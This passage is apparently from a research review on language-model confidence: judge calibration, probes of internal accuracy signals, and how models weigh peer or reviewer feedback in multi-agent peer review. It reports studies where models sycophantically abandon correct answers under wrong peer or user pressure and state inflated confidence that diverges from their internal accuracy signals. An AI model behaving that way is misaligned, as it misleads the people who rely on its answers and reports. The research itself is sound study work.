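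| Judge | Accuracy, plain prompt (%) | Calibration error, plain prompt (%) | Calibration error, longer prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3 | 8.0 | 4.1 |
| o1 | 80.6 | 11.0 | 5.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.7 | 11.2 | 4.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 81.3 | 8.4 | 5.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.7 | 17.7 | 13.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.4 | 9.7 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.3 | 12.7 | 9.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.9 | 9.1 | 3.3 |
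| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.5 | 10.2 | 8.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.3 | 13.1 | 11.2 |

The newer judges (the last five rows) are no better calibrated than the older ones. With the plain prompt, the average error is 11.0% for the newer group and 11.3% for the older. With the longer prompt, the newer group is slightly worse, at 7.9% against 6.7%. Unlike the older judges, however, the newer ones do not lose accuracy with the longer prompt.

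Hsiao also measured how evenly the judges used the scale, and the longer prompt made them use more of it. This doesn't show that the ceiling problem is solved, because a judge that gave random scores would do perfectly on that measure. In a more useful test, judges scored several summaries of the same document, and Hsiao checked whether the scores put them in the same order as human experts did. On this test, stated confidence improved steadily from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, while a method based on token probabilities fluctuated. Hsiao could compare the two methods only on OpenAI's models because Claude has never provided token probabilities and Gemini has stopped doing so.

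That test compares work on the same task, as an agent receiving feedback must. But a judge stating its confidence that a summary is good is mainly rating the summary, while a reviewer stating confidence in its criticism is rating its own review. A judge may rank ten summaries well without knowing which of its own objections are mistaken. Hsiao also deliberately left out mathematics and programming, the usual subjects of peer review experiments.

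One of the question sets in the study by Michael and colleagues is closer to reviewing. The models read questions paired with answers, about half of which were deliberately false, and stated their confidence that each answer was correct. On average they were overconfident, so they leaned towards approving what they read. A reviewer with the same tendency would let errors through, as both reviewers did in the egg-basket problem.

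Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether a model's stated confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. They showed six open models the same answer to a multiple-choice question, either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. On average, stated confidence was 18 points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own. The difference ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35 for Qwen3 30B.

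Calibration was also better when the answer came from the user, but the design favours that result. The models rated all four options for each question, and three were wrong, so anything that lowered the scores would tend to improve calibration. This problem does not affect the difference in confidence itself, because the answers were identical.

The scores of authors and reviewers in peer review may therefore not be comparable. An author that rates its own solution at 95 and a reviewer that rates the same solution at 77 could have the same information about it. A program that weighed answer confidence against feedback confidence would then favour the author for no good reason. Feedback confidence may also have this bias, since the reviewer has just written the feedback it is rating, but Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did not test that case.

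A judge's verdict can also be less stable than a single score suggests. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), every model tested changed a substantial share of its verdicts when the researchers asked again in different words or argued for the opposite verdict.

None of these studies has a critic write feedback on a full solution and then checks the feedback against the critic's score. For untrained models, the most direct evidence is still the 1,200 reviews by gpt-3.5-turbo that Xu and colleagues marked by hand. Newer judges have not become better calibrated, so the better results on answers may not carry over to feedback.

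### The effect of how the question is asked

Dai and Wang tested whether the choice of scale affects the quality of confidence scores. They asked for confidence on scales ranging from 0–5 to 0–100 and measured how well the scores separated each model's right answers from its wrong ones, relative to its ability at the task. On this measure, 1 means the scores capture all the information they could, and 0 means they capture none. All the models did best on the 0–20 scale. Switching from 0–100 to 0–20 raised GPT-5.2's result from 0.92 to 0.95 and Llama 4 Maverick's from 0.82 to 0.89.

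The scale from 0 to 10, close to the one in the original peer review prompt, did slightly worse than 0 to 100 for GPT-5.2 (0.90) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.73 against 0.74). Changing it to 20 points would take no extra work, but the benefit is small and may partly come from the measure. Dai and Wang divide scores into high and low at 90% and 95% of the scale, and a scale from 0 to 10 has no value between 9 and 10. Other changes to the range were less successful. When the scale ran from 60 to 100, the models' answers stayed near the top.

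Wording can have a larger effect on calibration. Hsiao tested the parts of the longer prompt separately and found that the warning about overconfidence produced nearly all the improvement. It lowered the calibration error by 4.5 points in older models and 3.6 in newer ones. Asking the judge to argue both sides, without the warning, had almost no effect. The judge receives the same warning whether or not it has been overconfident, so the warning may only be lowering its confidence scores in general. That would improve calibration without helping a receiver decide which verdicts to trust.

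*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that most benchmarks use a single prompt wording. A model's ranking may therefore not hold in another set-up. Gemini 3.1 Pro shared first place in ConfidenceBench, but it had the second-highest calibration error of the six models that Dai and Wang tested, and the highest of Hsiao's newer judges with either prompt. These tests differed in their questions and measures as well as their prompts, so wording alone may not explain the results. A team that wants to use a model's confidence scores as weights would still have to test them on its own task with its own prompt.

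It is less clear whether a model should reason before it states its confidence. The reasoning models in the study by Michael and colleagues scored much better than the others, but they also differ in size, age and training. ConfidenceBench allows a cleaner comparison because it tests GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort. Its Brier score was 0.141 at the low setting, 0.117 at the standard one and 0.121 at the high one. Reasoning therefore seems to help up to the standard setting but not beyond it, although part of the gain may come from better answers. In Hsiao's experiment, adding free-form reasoning before the verdict did not significantly change calibration in either generation of judges.

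None of these comparisons keeps the reasoning the same and changes only whether the score is requested before or after it. The strongest claim that reasoning harms stated confidence rests instead on evidence from the models' internal activity.

### Accuracy signals inside the model

Each layer of a language model represents every token as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. A linear probe is a weighted sum of those numbers. Researchers fit the weights on labelled examples so that the sum predicts, for example, whether the model will answer correctly.

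In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) fitted such probes to versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. They had each model answer every question 50 times and trained a probe to predict the share of correct answers. In Qwen2.5, the probe's output correlated at 0.80 with actual accuracy, even though the prompt never mentioned confidence. A second probe predicted the number the model stated when asked only how confident it was.

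The weights of a probe define a direction in the space of activations, and the cosine of the angle between two directions u and v measures how similar they are:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions coincide, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. It stayed below 0.04 in every layer for the two probes in Qwen2.5. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has usable information about its own accuracy that its stated confidence does not reflect.

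They also showed that a direction in the model's activations controls the confidence it states. They took the average difference between activations when a model stated high confidence and when it stated low confidence, then added multiples of that vector while the model was writing its score. On mathematics problems, this moved Mistral's average stated confidence from 65% down to 23% or up to 99%. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) reports that a small set of model components inflates stated confidence, and confirms this by intervening on those components.

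The claim about reasoning comes from comparing two prompts. When Qwen2.5 rated its confidence without solving the problem, the directions for high confidence and high accuracy were weakly aligned, with a cosine of up to 0.26. When it solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same reply, the cosine fell as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar call this reasoning contamination. It is weak evidence for asking larger models to rate their confidence before solving a problem, because the result is hard to reconcile with the good scores of reasoning models and comes from a 7-billion-parameter model without chat training.

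The near-zero cosine is also weaker evidence than it sounds. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. Perpendicular probes can also give the same readings. Suppose the activations had only two numbers, which were always equal. A probe that read the first and one that read the second would have a cosine of 0, yet their outputs would always agree. The better evidence for a gap is that the probe predicts accuracy well while the stated number does not.

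The more important limit for peer review is that the probe uses activations from before the model begins its answer. Miao and Ungar take them at the last token of the prompt, so the signal can reflect only how likely the model is to get the question right, not whether a particular answer is right. Two copies of one model given the same prompt would have the same activations there, and so the same probe reading, even if they went on to give different answers. A receiver therefore could not use the probe to decide which copy to believe.

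A probe that reads the end of the answer does not have this limit. Cacioli's best probe was of this kind and reached an AUROC of 0.837 on Gemma 3 4B, compared with 0.554 for the model's stated confidence. The probe's AUROC pools answers to different questions, so it does not establish how well the probe would choose between conflicting answers to the same question.

Probes also do not show that a model uses the information they find. A probe is trained on answers already marked right or wrong, and the model does not have those marks when it states its confidence. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), probes could predict whether an answer was correct even from parts of the network where changing the activations had no effect on the stated number. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) reports that a probe can detect an error partway through a computation but still fail to predict what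 the model will do. On that study's task, stated confidence worked more like a yes-or-no check on whether the final output looked plausible than like a graded report on the reasoning behind it.

Miao and Ungar, like Cacioli, probed models with four to eight billion parameters. Outsiders cannot inspect the activations of closed models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. Even with an open model, a receiver sees only the text that the sender wrote. To use an internal signal, whoever runs the group would have to read it from the sender's activations and pass it to the receiver.

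## Do models give more weight to feedback with a higher score?

A confidence score helps only if it is informative and the receiving model uses it, and trusting an uninformative score does harm. Researchers have often tested how models respond to advice of varying reliability, but they have usually varied something other than the adviser's own confidence score.

### The standard set by Bayes' rule

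Suppose a question has two possible answers. The receiver thinks its own answer is right with probability c, and an adviser that is right with probability r chooses the other one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the receiver's answer is right becomes

c(1 − r) / (c(1 − r) + (1 − c)r)

When a receiver is 80% sure of its answer and an adviser that is right 70% of the time disagrees, the receiver's confidence should fall to 0.24 / 0.38, or about 63%. If the adviser is right 90% of the time, the receiver's confidence should fall to 0.08 / 0.26, or about 31%, and it should switch answers. In general, the receiver should switch only when the adviser's accuracy, r, is greater than the receiver's initial confidence, c. An adviser that is right half the time should have no effect. If the 70% adviser had agreed, the receiver's confidence should have risen to about 90%.

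*CONCAT* (2026), a method for forming teams of agents, uses this rule to estimate how much a receiver gains from hearing a challenger. It counts a gain only if the receiver ends up more confident than it began, in whichever answer it then prefers. For a receiver that is 80% sure, the challenger's confidence has to exceed 94%. That seems too strict, because when a challenger that is 90% sure disagrees with this receiver, switching to the challenger's answer raises the chance of being right from 31% to 69%, yet *CONCAT* counts no gain.

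In peer review, r is the accuracy of the feedback, which may differ from its stated score. If a reviewer's 9s are right only 60% of the time, the receiver should treat a 9 as 60%, so a receiver that seems to underrate high scores may be weighting them correctly. The formula also assumes that the adviser's errors are independent of the receiver's. If a receiver is 80% confident and two independent advisers, each right 70% of the time, both disagree with it, its confidence should fall to 42%. If the advisers are copies of one model that always make the same mistakes, the second adds no information, and the receiver's confidence should fall only to 63%.

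### An adviser with a stated accuracy

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, compared models with this standard. A model first chose between two latitudes for a city. A second prompt described another language model, gave its accuracy on these questions, from 50% to 100% in steps of ten, and reported its answer. The experimenters invented this adviser, so they could make it agree, disagree or give no answer. They also either showed the receiving model its first answer or replaced that answer with "xx". The main receiving model was Gemma 3 12B, a Google model that got about 76% of such questions right alone. The experimenters measured its confidence using calibrated token probabilities.

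Across all conditions, Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its initial answer and 32.5% when it could not. When the adviser disagreed, the rates were 39.2% and 85.0%. Gemma switched more often when the adviser's stated accuracy was higher, whether or not it could see its initial answer. For the hidden-answer condition, Kumaran and colleagues also found the initial confidence at which Gemma switched half the time.

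| Stated accuracy of the adviser | Switching point under Bayes' rule | Gemma's actual switching point |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

Gemma switched its answer more often when the adviser's stated accuracy was higher, but it switched far too readily. When the prompt described the adviser as no better than chance, Gemma still switched more than half the time unless its initial confidence was above 77%. When the stated accuracy was above 70%, it switched almost every time. Most verbalised scores fall in that range, so a model like Gemma might treat an 8 and a 10 alike.

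Gemma's confidence showed the same pattern. When its first answer was hidden, opposing advice left its confidence in that answer an average of 30 points below the Bayesian figure. Kumaran and colleagues report that the typical shift was 2.58 times the correct size after opposing advice and 1.10 times after supporting advice. The 2.58 may be too high, because the correct shift is zero for a 50% adviser and small when the receiver is nearly certain, and dividing by small numbers inflates an average. Still, the ratio for opposing advice was also well above 1 for a larger Gemma (3.40) and for GPT-4o (2.44).

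In the peer review protocol the receiver can see its own solution, so the condition where the model sees its own answer is more relevant. In that condition, Gemma's confidence after opposing advice ended about 9 points above the Bayesian figure. Seeing its own answer made it overconfident, by 21 points when the adviser gave no answer, and this more than offset its overreaction to disagreement. In the larger Gemma the two errors almost cancelled out. GPT-4o, however, switched in 83.8% of cases with its answer in view, only slightly less than the 87.9% without, and its confidence ended 25 points below the Bayesian figure. One model may therefore slightly underrate the same advice that another greatly overrates.

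Seeing the answer made Gemma less likely to change it only when the prompt presented the answer as Gemma's own. When the prompt attributed the visible answer to another model, Gemma changed it 33.2% of the time, about as often as when the answer was hidden (31.3%). This fits Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' finding that models rate an answer more highly when it appears as their own.

The experimenters supplied the percentages in this experiment as track records. They told the receiver in the prompt that the adviser "is known to have" a certain accuracy, which gave it no reason to doubt the figure. A reviewer's score of 7 out of 10 is the reviewer's own claim about a single piece of feedback, and it may be inflated. A model could respond sensibly to one kind of figure and mishandle the other.

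### Stated reliability in other models

Newer models also respond to a source's track record. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested two GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on exam questions that each model had answered correctly. They added a claim supporting a wrong option and stated what percentage of earlier questions its source had got right. The models adopted the wrong option more often as that percentage rose.

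How much more weight models give to feedback with a higher score varies a great deal. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) gave models wrong suggestions, told them the source was correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time, and counted how often they followed the suggestions.

| Model | 20% reliable | 50% reliable | 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Gemma | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
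| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |

Gemma responded strongly to a source's reliability figure, Claude responded only to the highest figure, and GPT-5.4 hardly responded. Qwen3-32B followed sources of low and high reliability about equally often. GPT-5.4 rarely followed suggestions, which looks like good judgement because every suggestion in the test was wrong. The test cannot show whether it would also ignore a 90% source that was right, and so miss useful advice.

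Models can also follow sources that deserve no trust. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), a Gemma and a Qwen model read a prediction from a source with a declared accuracy. With four options, a source that is right 25% of the time does no better than chance, so its choice should have no effect. If a source is never right, the model should rule its choice out. Both models moved substantially towards the suggested option in both cases. Like Gemma's response to the 50% adviser, this suggests that part of the influence comes from the answer itself, regardless of the number given with it.

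*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) estimated how much weight models gave each adviser. Nine models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, played a doctor, a lawyer or an investment analyst who had to choose between two equally likely options. Each model received one clue and the verdicts of one to three advisers, and the prompt stated how accurate the clue and the advisers were. A weight of 1 means that a verdict moved the model's confidence, measured in log-odds, exactly as far as Bayes' rule requires. The models gave AI advisers a weight of 1.56 when the advisers were right 55% of the time, 0.66 at 66.7% and 0.71 at 70%, and they gave human advisers nearly the same weights.

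The models gave more weight to more accurate advice, but the increase was too small. Converted back into probabilities, their weights for advice that was 55%, 66.7% and 70% accurate were about 58%, 61% and 65%. The study attributes the excess weight at 55% to something like social pressure, which dominates when the evidence is weak. That is possible, since the models gave their own clue a weight of only 0.81 in the 55% task. However, the study used a different scenario for each accuracy level, so the difference may partly reflect how models reason about law or medicine.

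These models gave too little weight to a 70% adviser, whereas Gemma in the latitude experiment gave far too much. In the doctor and lawyer scenarios, the models had every probability needed for the calculation in the prompt and were told to reason step by step, but Gemma had to weigh the advice against its own knowledge of geography and answer at once. Weighing a reviewer's score is closer to the latitude task, because the prompt doesn't give the receiver the odds that its own solution is right.

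### Perceived confidence in a peer

*Herd Behavior* (Cho, Guntuku and Ungar, 2025) reports that a model is most likely to change its answer when its own confidence is low and its "perceived confidence" in the peer is high. Perceived confidence is the probability that the model itself assigned to the peer's answer before hearing from the peer. The peers did not state their confidence, so the experiment does not directly test whether models give more weight to feedback with a higher score.

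The experiment used two agents and multiple-choice questions, and the experimenters chose the peer's answer from the receiver's own ranking of the options. When the peer gave the receiver's second choice, the receiver switched 48% of the time, averaged over six sets of questions. When the peer gave the receiver's least likely option, it switched 29% of the time. A model therefore switches more readily to an answer it had nearly given. That is reasonable behaviour, but it is only weak evidence of whether the receiver would give more weight to an answer scored 9 than to one scored 5. The switching did not improve accuracy, which fell significantly on the factual questions after the receiver heard its second choice from a peer.

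Cho and colleagues also varied the peer's description while having it always give the receiver's second choice. Receivers changed 51% of their answers when the peer had a graduate degree and 46% when it had a high school diploma. They changed 54% for an employer and 52% for an employee, and 55% for an expert in the question's subject and 48% for an expert in something else. These gaps of two to seven points are much smaller than the 19-point gap between a peer that gave the receiver's second choice and one that gave its last.

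### Tone, authority and group labels

Tone is a closer substitute for a score, because a speaker can express more or less confidence in the same answer. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Conformity in Large Language Models*, had up to nine simulated participants give the same wrong answer before the model's turn. Some participants spoke neutrally ("I think it is Kings"), some confidently ("I am sure it is Kings") and some with doubt ("I guess it's Kings"). The models consistently followed the wrong answer more often when the wording was confident than when it was neutral.

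Compared with neutral wording, doubtful wording made Llama 3 and Gemma 2 follow the group less, as they should, but made Mistral and Qwen2 follow it more. If numerical scores work the same way, a low score would not reliably protect a receiver from bad feedback. However, these models are all small and now old, and a unanimous group is a stronger influence than a single reviewer. Zhu and colleagues also found that models with lower initial confidence, measured mainly from token probabilities, were more likely to conform.

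Reading another answer can have a very large effect on a model, and any effect of tone comes on top of that. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, asked six small open models a question, inserted six lines asserting a wrong option, and asked again. When the lines just repeated "The answer is B" and named no speaker, the models abandoned 66.5% of their right answers. Attributing the lines to "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on lowered this to 57.4%, and attributing them to a panel of expert professors raised it to 79.4%. Only asking the models to double-check, without suggesting an answer, led them to abandon 10.3%. *Not One Belief* (2026) separated the claim that a model is wrong from the alternative answer offered with it, and found that for short factual questions the alternative accounts for almost all of the effect.

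A test of scores therefore needs the control that the 2023 experiment lacked, the same feedback with its scores deleted.

Models tend to switch to answers backed by peers with authority labels, whether those answers are right or wrong. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) gave four open models the answers of six simulated peers, some with titles such as "team leader". As the number of titled peers rose from one to five, the share of answers that changed to the option those peers backed increased by about 30 percentage points when that option was right and 28 when it was wrong.

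Even a meaningless group label can affect how often a model adopts its peers' answer. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed each of 12 open models the same wrong answer from seven peers. The models adopted it 13.3% of the time when the peers had no group label, 16.7% when the peers belonged to the model's own group and 7.6% when they belonged to another. The rate was lowest when the groups were arbitrary colours, with a model in Group Blue following a wrong majority from Group Green only 4.2% of the time. When the models reasoned before answering, the rate without labels fell to 6.7% and most of the group effects disappeared. A receiver that reasons about the feedback may therefore be less sensitive to such cues than these experiments suggest, though nobody has established whether the same is true of a stated score.

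### Misleading right models and correcting wrong ones

A good receiver changes its answer when the feedback is right and keeps it when the feedback is wrong. Qu and colleagues conclude that models fall short of this because peers mislead models that were right more easily than they correct models that were wrong. When six peers all gave the same wrong answer, harmful revision (the share of right answers that became wrong) was 62.9%. When all six gave the right answer, beneficial revision (the share of wrong answers that became right) was 51.5%. With a mixed group, harmful revision was 15.6% and beneficial revision was 32.7%. Compared with the mixed group, unanimous wrong peers therefore raised harmful revision by 47 percentage points, while unanimous right peers raised beneficial revision by 19.

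Qu and colleagues point out that the questions a model first gets wrong are probably harder, and that the peers gave no reasons that could have helped. The mixed group is also an awkward baseline because it already leaned towards the right answer, with three peers giving that answer and three each giving a different wrong one. Moving from that group to unanimous right peers is a much smaller change than moving to unanimous wrong ones.

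Hu and Qu used the same pool of questions but compared each result with that of a plain request to check the answer. The asymmetry almost disappears against that baseline.

| Comparison | Harmful revision, with wrong peers | Beneficial revision, with right peers |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed peers, then six peers who agree | 15.6% → 62.9% | 32.7% → 51.5% |
| Plain request to check, then six lines with no speaker | 10.3% → 66.5% | 7.6% → 63.1% |
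| Plain request to check, then a panel of experts | 10.3% → 79.4% | 7.6% → 78.4% |

The two studies used different prompts and partly different models, so the results in the lower rows do not disprove the result in the top row. The top row also does not show the large differences between models. Qwen2.5 7B nearly always revised its answer to match unanimous peers, whether the change was harmful (95.5%) or beneficial (98.2%), while Gemma 2 9B rarely did (18.4% and 5.0%). The firmer conclusion is that these small models follow a unanimous group about as readily when it is wrong as when it is right, and possibly a little more readily when it is wrong.

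Even a symmetrical receiver can lose by listening. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that advice helps only above a certain reliability, and that this threshold depends on the receiver as well as the source. If the receiver's accuracy is G without advice, P₊ after right advice and P₋ after wrong advice, then for a receiver that does better after right advice than after wrong, the source must be right more often than

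(G − P₋) / (P₊ − P₋)

Suppose a receiver gets 60% of questions right without advice, abandons 62.9% of its right answers after wrong advice, and corrects 51.5% of its wrong answers after right advice. If advice has no other effects, the receiver's accuracy is about 81% after right advice and 22% after wrong advice, so advice must be right more than about 65% of the time to improve its accuracy. This threshold would be 60% if the two revision rates were equal. Most of the threshold therefore comes from the receiver's own accuracy, because a model that is usually right has more right answers to lose.

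The theorem assumes that the receiver reacts to advice in the same way however reliable the source really is. An informative score could improve on this by making the receiver switch more often when the advice is likely to be right. Making the receiver more cautious about all advice does not achieve this. When Qu and colleagues asked models to reflect before settling on a final answer, harmful revision fell from 63.9% to 41.2% when peers were unanimously wrong, but beneficial revision also fell, from 52.7% to 33.4%, when peers were unanimously right.

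Much stronger models show the same trade-off. In experiments by Shapira and colleagues, half the suggestions were right and half were wrong. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of users' suggestions and only 27% of those from sources described as trustworthy, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. System prompts that warned against deferring to the user lowered both rates together.

### Scores that the reviewer gives itself

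No published experiment appears to have given an untrained receiver identical feedback and varied only the reviewer's stated score. Lin and Hooi changed the prompt as well as the number, and Fan and colleagues replaced real scores with random ones but used a trained receiver. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* also trains its receivers, on the grounds that agents may ignore or misuse even well-calibrated scores. Given the evidence on track records, tone and titles, many untrained models would probably respond to a stated score, but that evidence cannot show how strongly.

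Indirect evidence suggests that models can use an informative confidence score without being trained to. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, had pairs of agents solve a maze that each could see only part of. Messages containing the agents' stated probabilities were often no better than messages that only named a move. After a program corrected the probabilities, the agents consistently made better decisions. The receivers had no special training, so the quality of the original probabilities seems to have been at least part of the problem. However, these agents held different information about the maze, whereas reviewers usually look at the same problem and solution.

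In many groups, the confidence scores differ so little that the receiver can hardly use them as weights. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that between 78.5% and 95.6% of their agents' scores, depending on the model, were exactly 100. Their program listed the most confident peer first, which could have given that peer extra influence, but so many scores were tied that the order was close to arbitrary. The agents mostly adopted the answer that the most peers had given. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) likewise found that models conform more as the majority grows. A receiver that reads nine scores of 100 can still count how many peers gave each answer, so that number may influence it more than the peers' stated confidence.

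The receiver's own stated confidence has the same weakness. Bayes' rule calls for comparing the adviser's reliability with the receiver's confidence, but in *Not All Flips Are Conformity* that confidence would have been little better than guessing as a way to predict which agents would give way. On questions the agents disagreed about, those that went on to adopt a peer's answer merely because the peer had stated it averaged 96.7 in confidence before the exchange, and those that kept their own answer averaged 97.4.

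## How should a stated score be turned into a weight?

Models weigh one another's scores unreliably, so a program can do the weighing with a fixed formula. The choice of formula can then decide the outcome. For example, common formulas give different verdicts when one reviewer says a solution is wrong with a confidence of 0.9 and two others say it is right, each with a confidence of 0.6.

| Rule | Weight of a vote with score c | Total for "right" | Total for "wrong" | Verdict |
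|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head count | 1 | 2 | 1 | Right |
| Most confident reviewer | only the highest c counts | 0.6 | 0.9 | Wrong |
| Summed scores | c | 1.2 | 0.9 | Right |
| Summed scores after rescaling | f(c) | 2 × f(0.6) | f(0.9) | Depends on f |
| Log-odds | ln(c / (1 − c)) | 0.81 | 2.20 | Wrong |

### Letting the models decide

Some systems use no formula. They put the scores in a prompt and leave the weighting to whichever model makes the decision. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (Kaesberg, 2024), a master's thesis posted online in July 2026, tested this with Llama 3 agents that discussed a question under different personas. The agents then voted on the final answers, or a judge wrote a new answer based on them. In some runs, the prompt for this last step included a confidence score for each answer. The score was the agent's own estimate, the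 average probability of its words, or a measure of how little its answer had changed between rounds. Another variant gave every answer a score of 100%.

The fixed score adds a number but no information, so it serves as a control that Xu and colleagues lacked in 2023. On StrategyQA, all the variants' results were within one standard deviation of each other, and three other question sets showed no clear trend either. Kaesberg suggests that the agents may not make full use of the extra information.

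The test could easily have missed a small benefit. Each set had only 330 to 375 questions, which Kaesberg chose to give a margin of error of five points. All the agents were copies of one model, so their scores could not reflect differences in ability. The scores affected the outcome only through the prompt, so the result is not evidence against the formulas in the table.

### Counting, summing and rescaling

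With three reviewers and two possible verdicts, summing the scores almost always gives the same result as counting votes. If every score is between 0.5 and 1, the two reviewers who agree have a total of at least 1, so the third can at best tie. In a group of five, a minority of two wins only if its average score is more than 1.5 times the majority's, for example 0.95 against 0.6. Such gaps are rare when most stated scores are near the top of the scale.

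Taking the most confident reviewer's verdict has the opposite fault. One reviewer at 0.91 overrules any number of reviewers at 0.90, and when reviewers who disagree all state a confidence of 1, the program has to choose between them arbitrarily.

Chen, Saha and Bansal (2023), in *ReConcile*, keep the sum but stretch the scores first. Several different models answer a question, read each other's answers and scores, and answer again, until they agree or the rounds run out. The group's answer in each round is the y with the highest total

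sum of f(cᵢ) over the agents i that answered y

where f is a rescaling of the stated score. Chen and colleagues introduced it because models state consistently high scores, which makes small differences hard to use. In the three-reviewer case, "wrong" wins only if f(0.9) is more than twice f(0.6). A rescaling that turned 0.9 into 0.8 and 0.6 into 0.3 would do this, by 0.8 to 0.6. On StrategyQA, the weighted vote did better than both a majority vote and the most confident agent's answer, though that is only one dataset.

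The formula in the survey by Lin and colleagues adds up the rescaled scores for each answer, whereas Kaesberg describes the same method as taking an average. This difference can change the result because an average does not account for how many agents agree. Without rescaling, averaging would make "wrong" win in the example by 0.9 to 0.6.

The scores in this method also affect the agents that read them. *Reasoning Consensus* (2026) uses ReConcile as a baseline and prints the prompts for its version. Each agent sees the others' answers and confidence scores, and may change its own answer if another agent's reasoning is more convincing. The prompt has no instructions for using the scores, so each agent weighs them in its own way before the program weighs them again.

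### Log-odds weights

Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, asked how a group with a common goal but unequal abilities should choose between two options. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, give the answer as a theorem. If both options are equally likely beforehand and the voters err independently, the group is most likely to be right when each voter's weight is proportional to

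ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the probability that the voter is right.

This rule is another form of Bayes' rule. The critic's verdict multiplies the odds of "wrong" by 0.9/0.1 = 9. Each of the two approvals multiplies the odds of "right" by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so together they multiply them by 2.25. The odds therefore favour "wrong" by 9 to 2.25, or four to one. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum of votes.

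Shapley and Grofman describe a group of five in which two members are right 90% of the time and the other three 60%. An unweighted majority vote is right 87.7% of the time, which is worse than following one of the two best members. With log-odds weights, the two best members decide when they agree, and the other three break the tie when they don't. The group is then right 92.7% of the time. Many other sets of weights produce the same decisions, so the weights need not be exact.

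A voter's weight depends only on its own accuracy, but its influence also depends on the rest of the group. If three voters have accuracies of 55%, 60% and 70%, the best rule is to follow the third voter alone. If the first voter's accuracy rises to 65%, a simple majority becomes the best rule, although the other two weights have not changed.

The theorem assumes that the two verdicts are equally likely beforehand, which is rarely true in peer review. Lin and colleagues give a more general formula, which adds the prior log-odds to the total. In the 2023 experiment, a single gpt-3.5-turbo agent solved 75.3% of the GSM8K problems, so before any review the odds are about three to one that its solution is right. Evidence that favours "wrong" by four to one then makes the odds only four to three that the solution is wrong.

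That calculation treats the score as the reviewer's reliability. A reviewer might instead state how likely its verdict is to be right after allowing for the author's usual accuracy. A score of 60% for a solution that started with a 75% chance of being right would then be evidence against it, and the odds for "wrong" would be 36 to one. The usual request for a confidence score does not specify which one to report.

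### Overconfident reviewers

The theorem requires each voter's true accuracy, but a program has only the stated score. Suppose the critic states 0.9 but is right only 65% of the time. Its verdict then multiplies the odds that the answer is wrong by 0.65/0.35, or about 1.9, which is less than the 2.25 in the other direction from the two approvals. "Right" becomes the better verdict, by about 1.2 to one, as it does whenever the critic's true accuracy is below about 69%.

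Among the rules that add up votes, log-odds weighting is the most exposed to overconfidence because the weight rises more and more steeply as the score approaches 1. If a critic's true accuracy is 0.65, a stated score of 0.9 makes its weight 1.4 times too large when raw scores are summed and 3.5 times too large when log-odds are summed. For a stated 0.99, the weights are 1.5 and 7.4 times too large. A score of 1 has infinite weight, so one critic at 100% overrules everyone else, and two that contradict each other at 100% make the total undefined. Most of the scores that Bertalanič and Fortuna collected were exactly 100. A program would have to cap or correct such scores before using log-odds.

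Overconfidence does not always do much harm. If each of the three reviewers gave the same score to every solution, the log-odds rule would always follow the critic.

| Critic's true accuracy | Accuracy when the group follows the critic | Accuracy of a head count |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 79% |
| 65% | 65% | 67% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% |

Following the critic gains 11 points if its 0.9 is accurate and loses only two if the true figure is 0.65. The loss becomes serious when the confident reviewer is close to guessing. If inflation multiplies every reviewer's log-odds by the same factor, the verdict doesn't change, because the totals on both sides grow in the same proportion. Inflation does harm when one reviewer inflates its scores more than its peers do, or when high scores are more inflated than low ones.

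### Reviewers that make the same mistakes

Copies of one model often share errors, which violates the theorem's other condition, that reviewers err independently. If the two approving reviewers always err together, their approvals multiply the odds of "right" by 1.5 instead of 2.25, and the odds of "wrong" rise from four to one to six to one. If the critic's true accuracy is only 65%, this correction changes the verdict from "right" back to "wrong", at about 1.2 to one.

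Shared errors also make a unanimous group look too certain. Three independent approvals at 0.6 would justify a confidence of about 77%, but three from copies that always agree justify only 60%.

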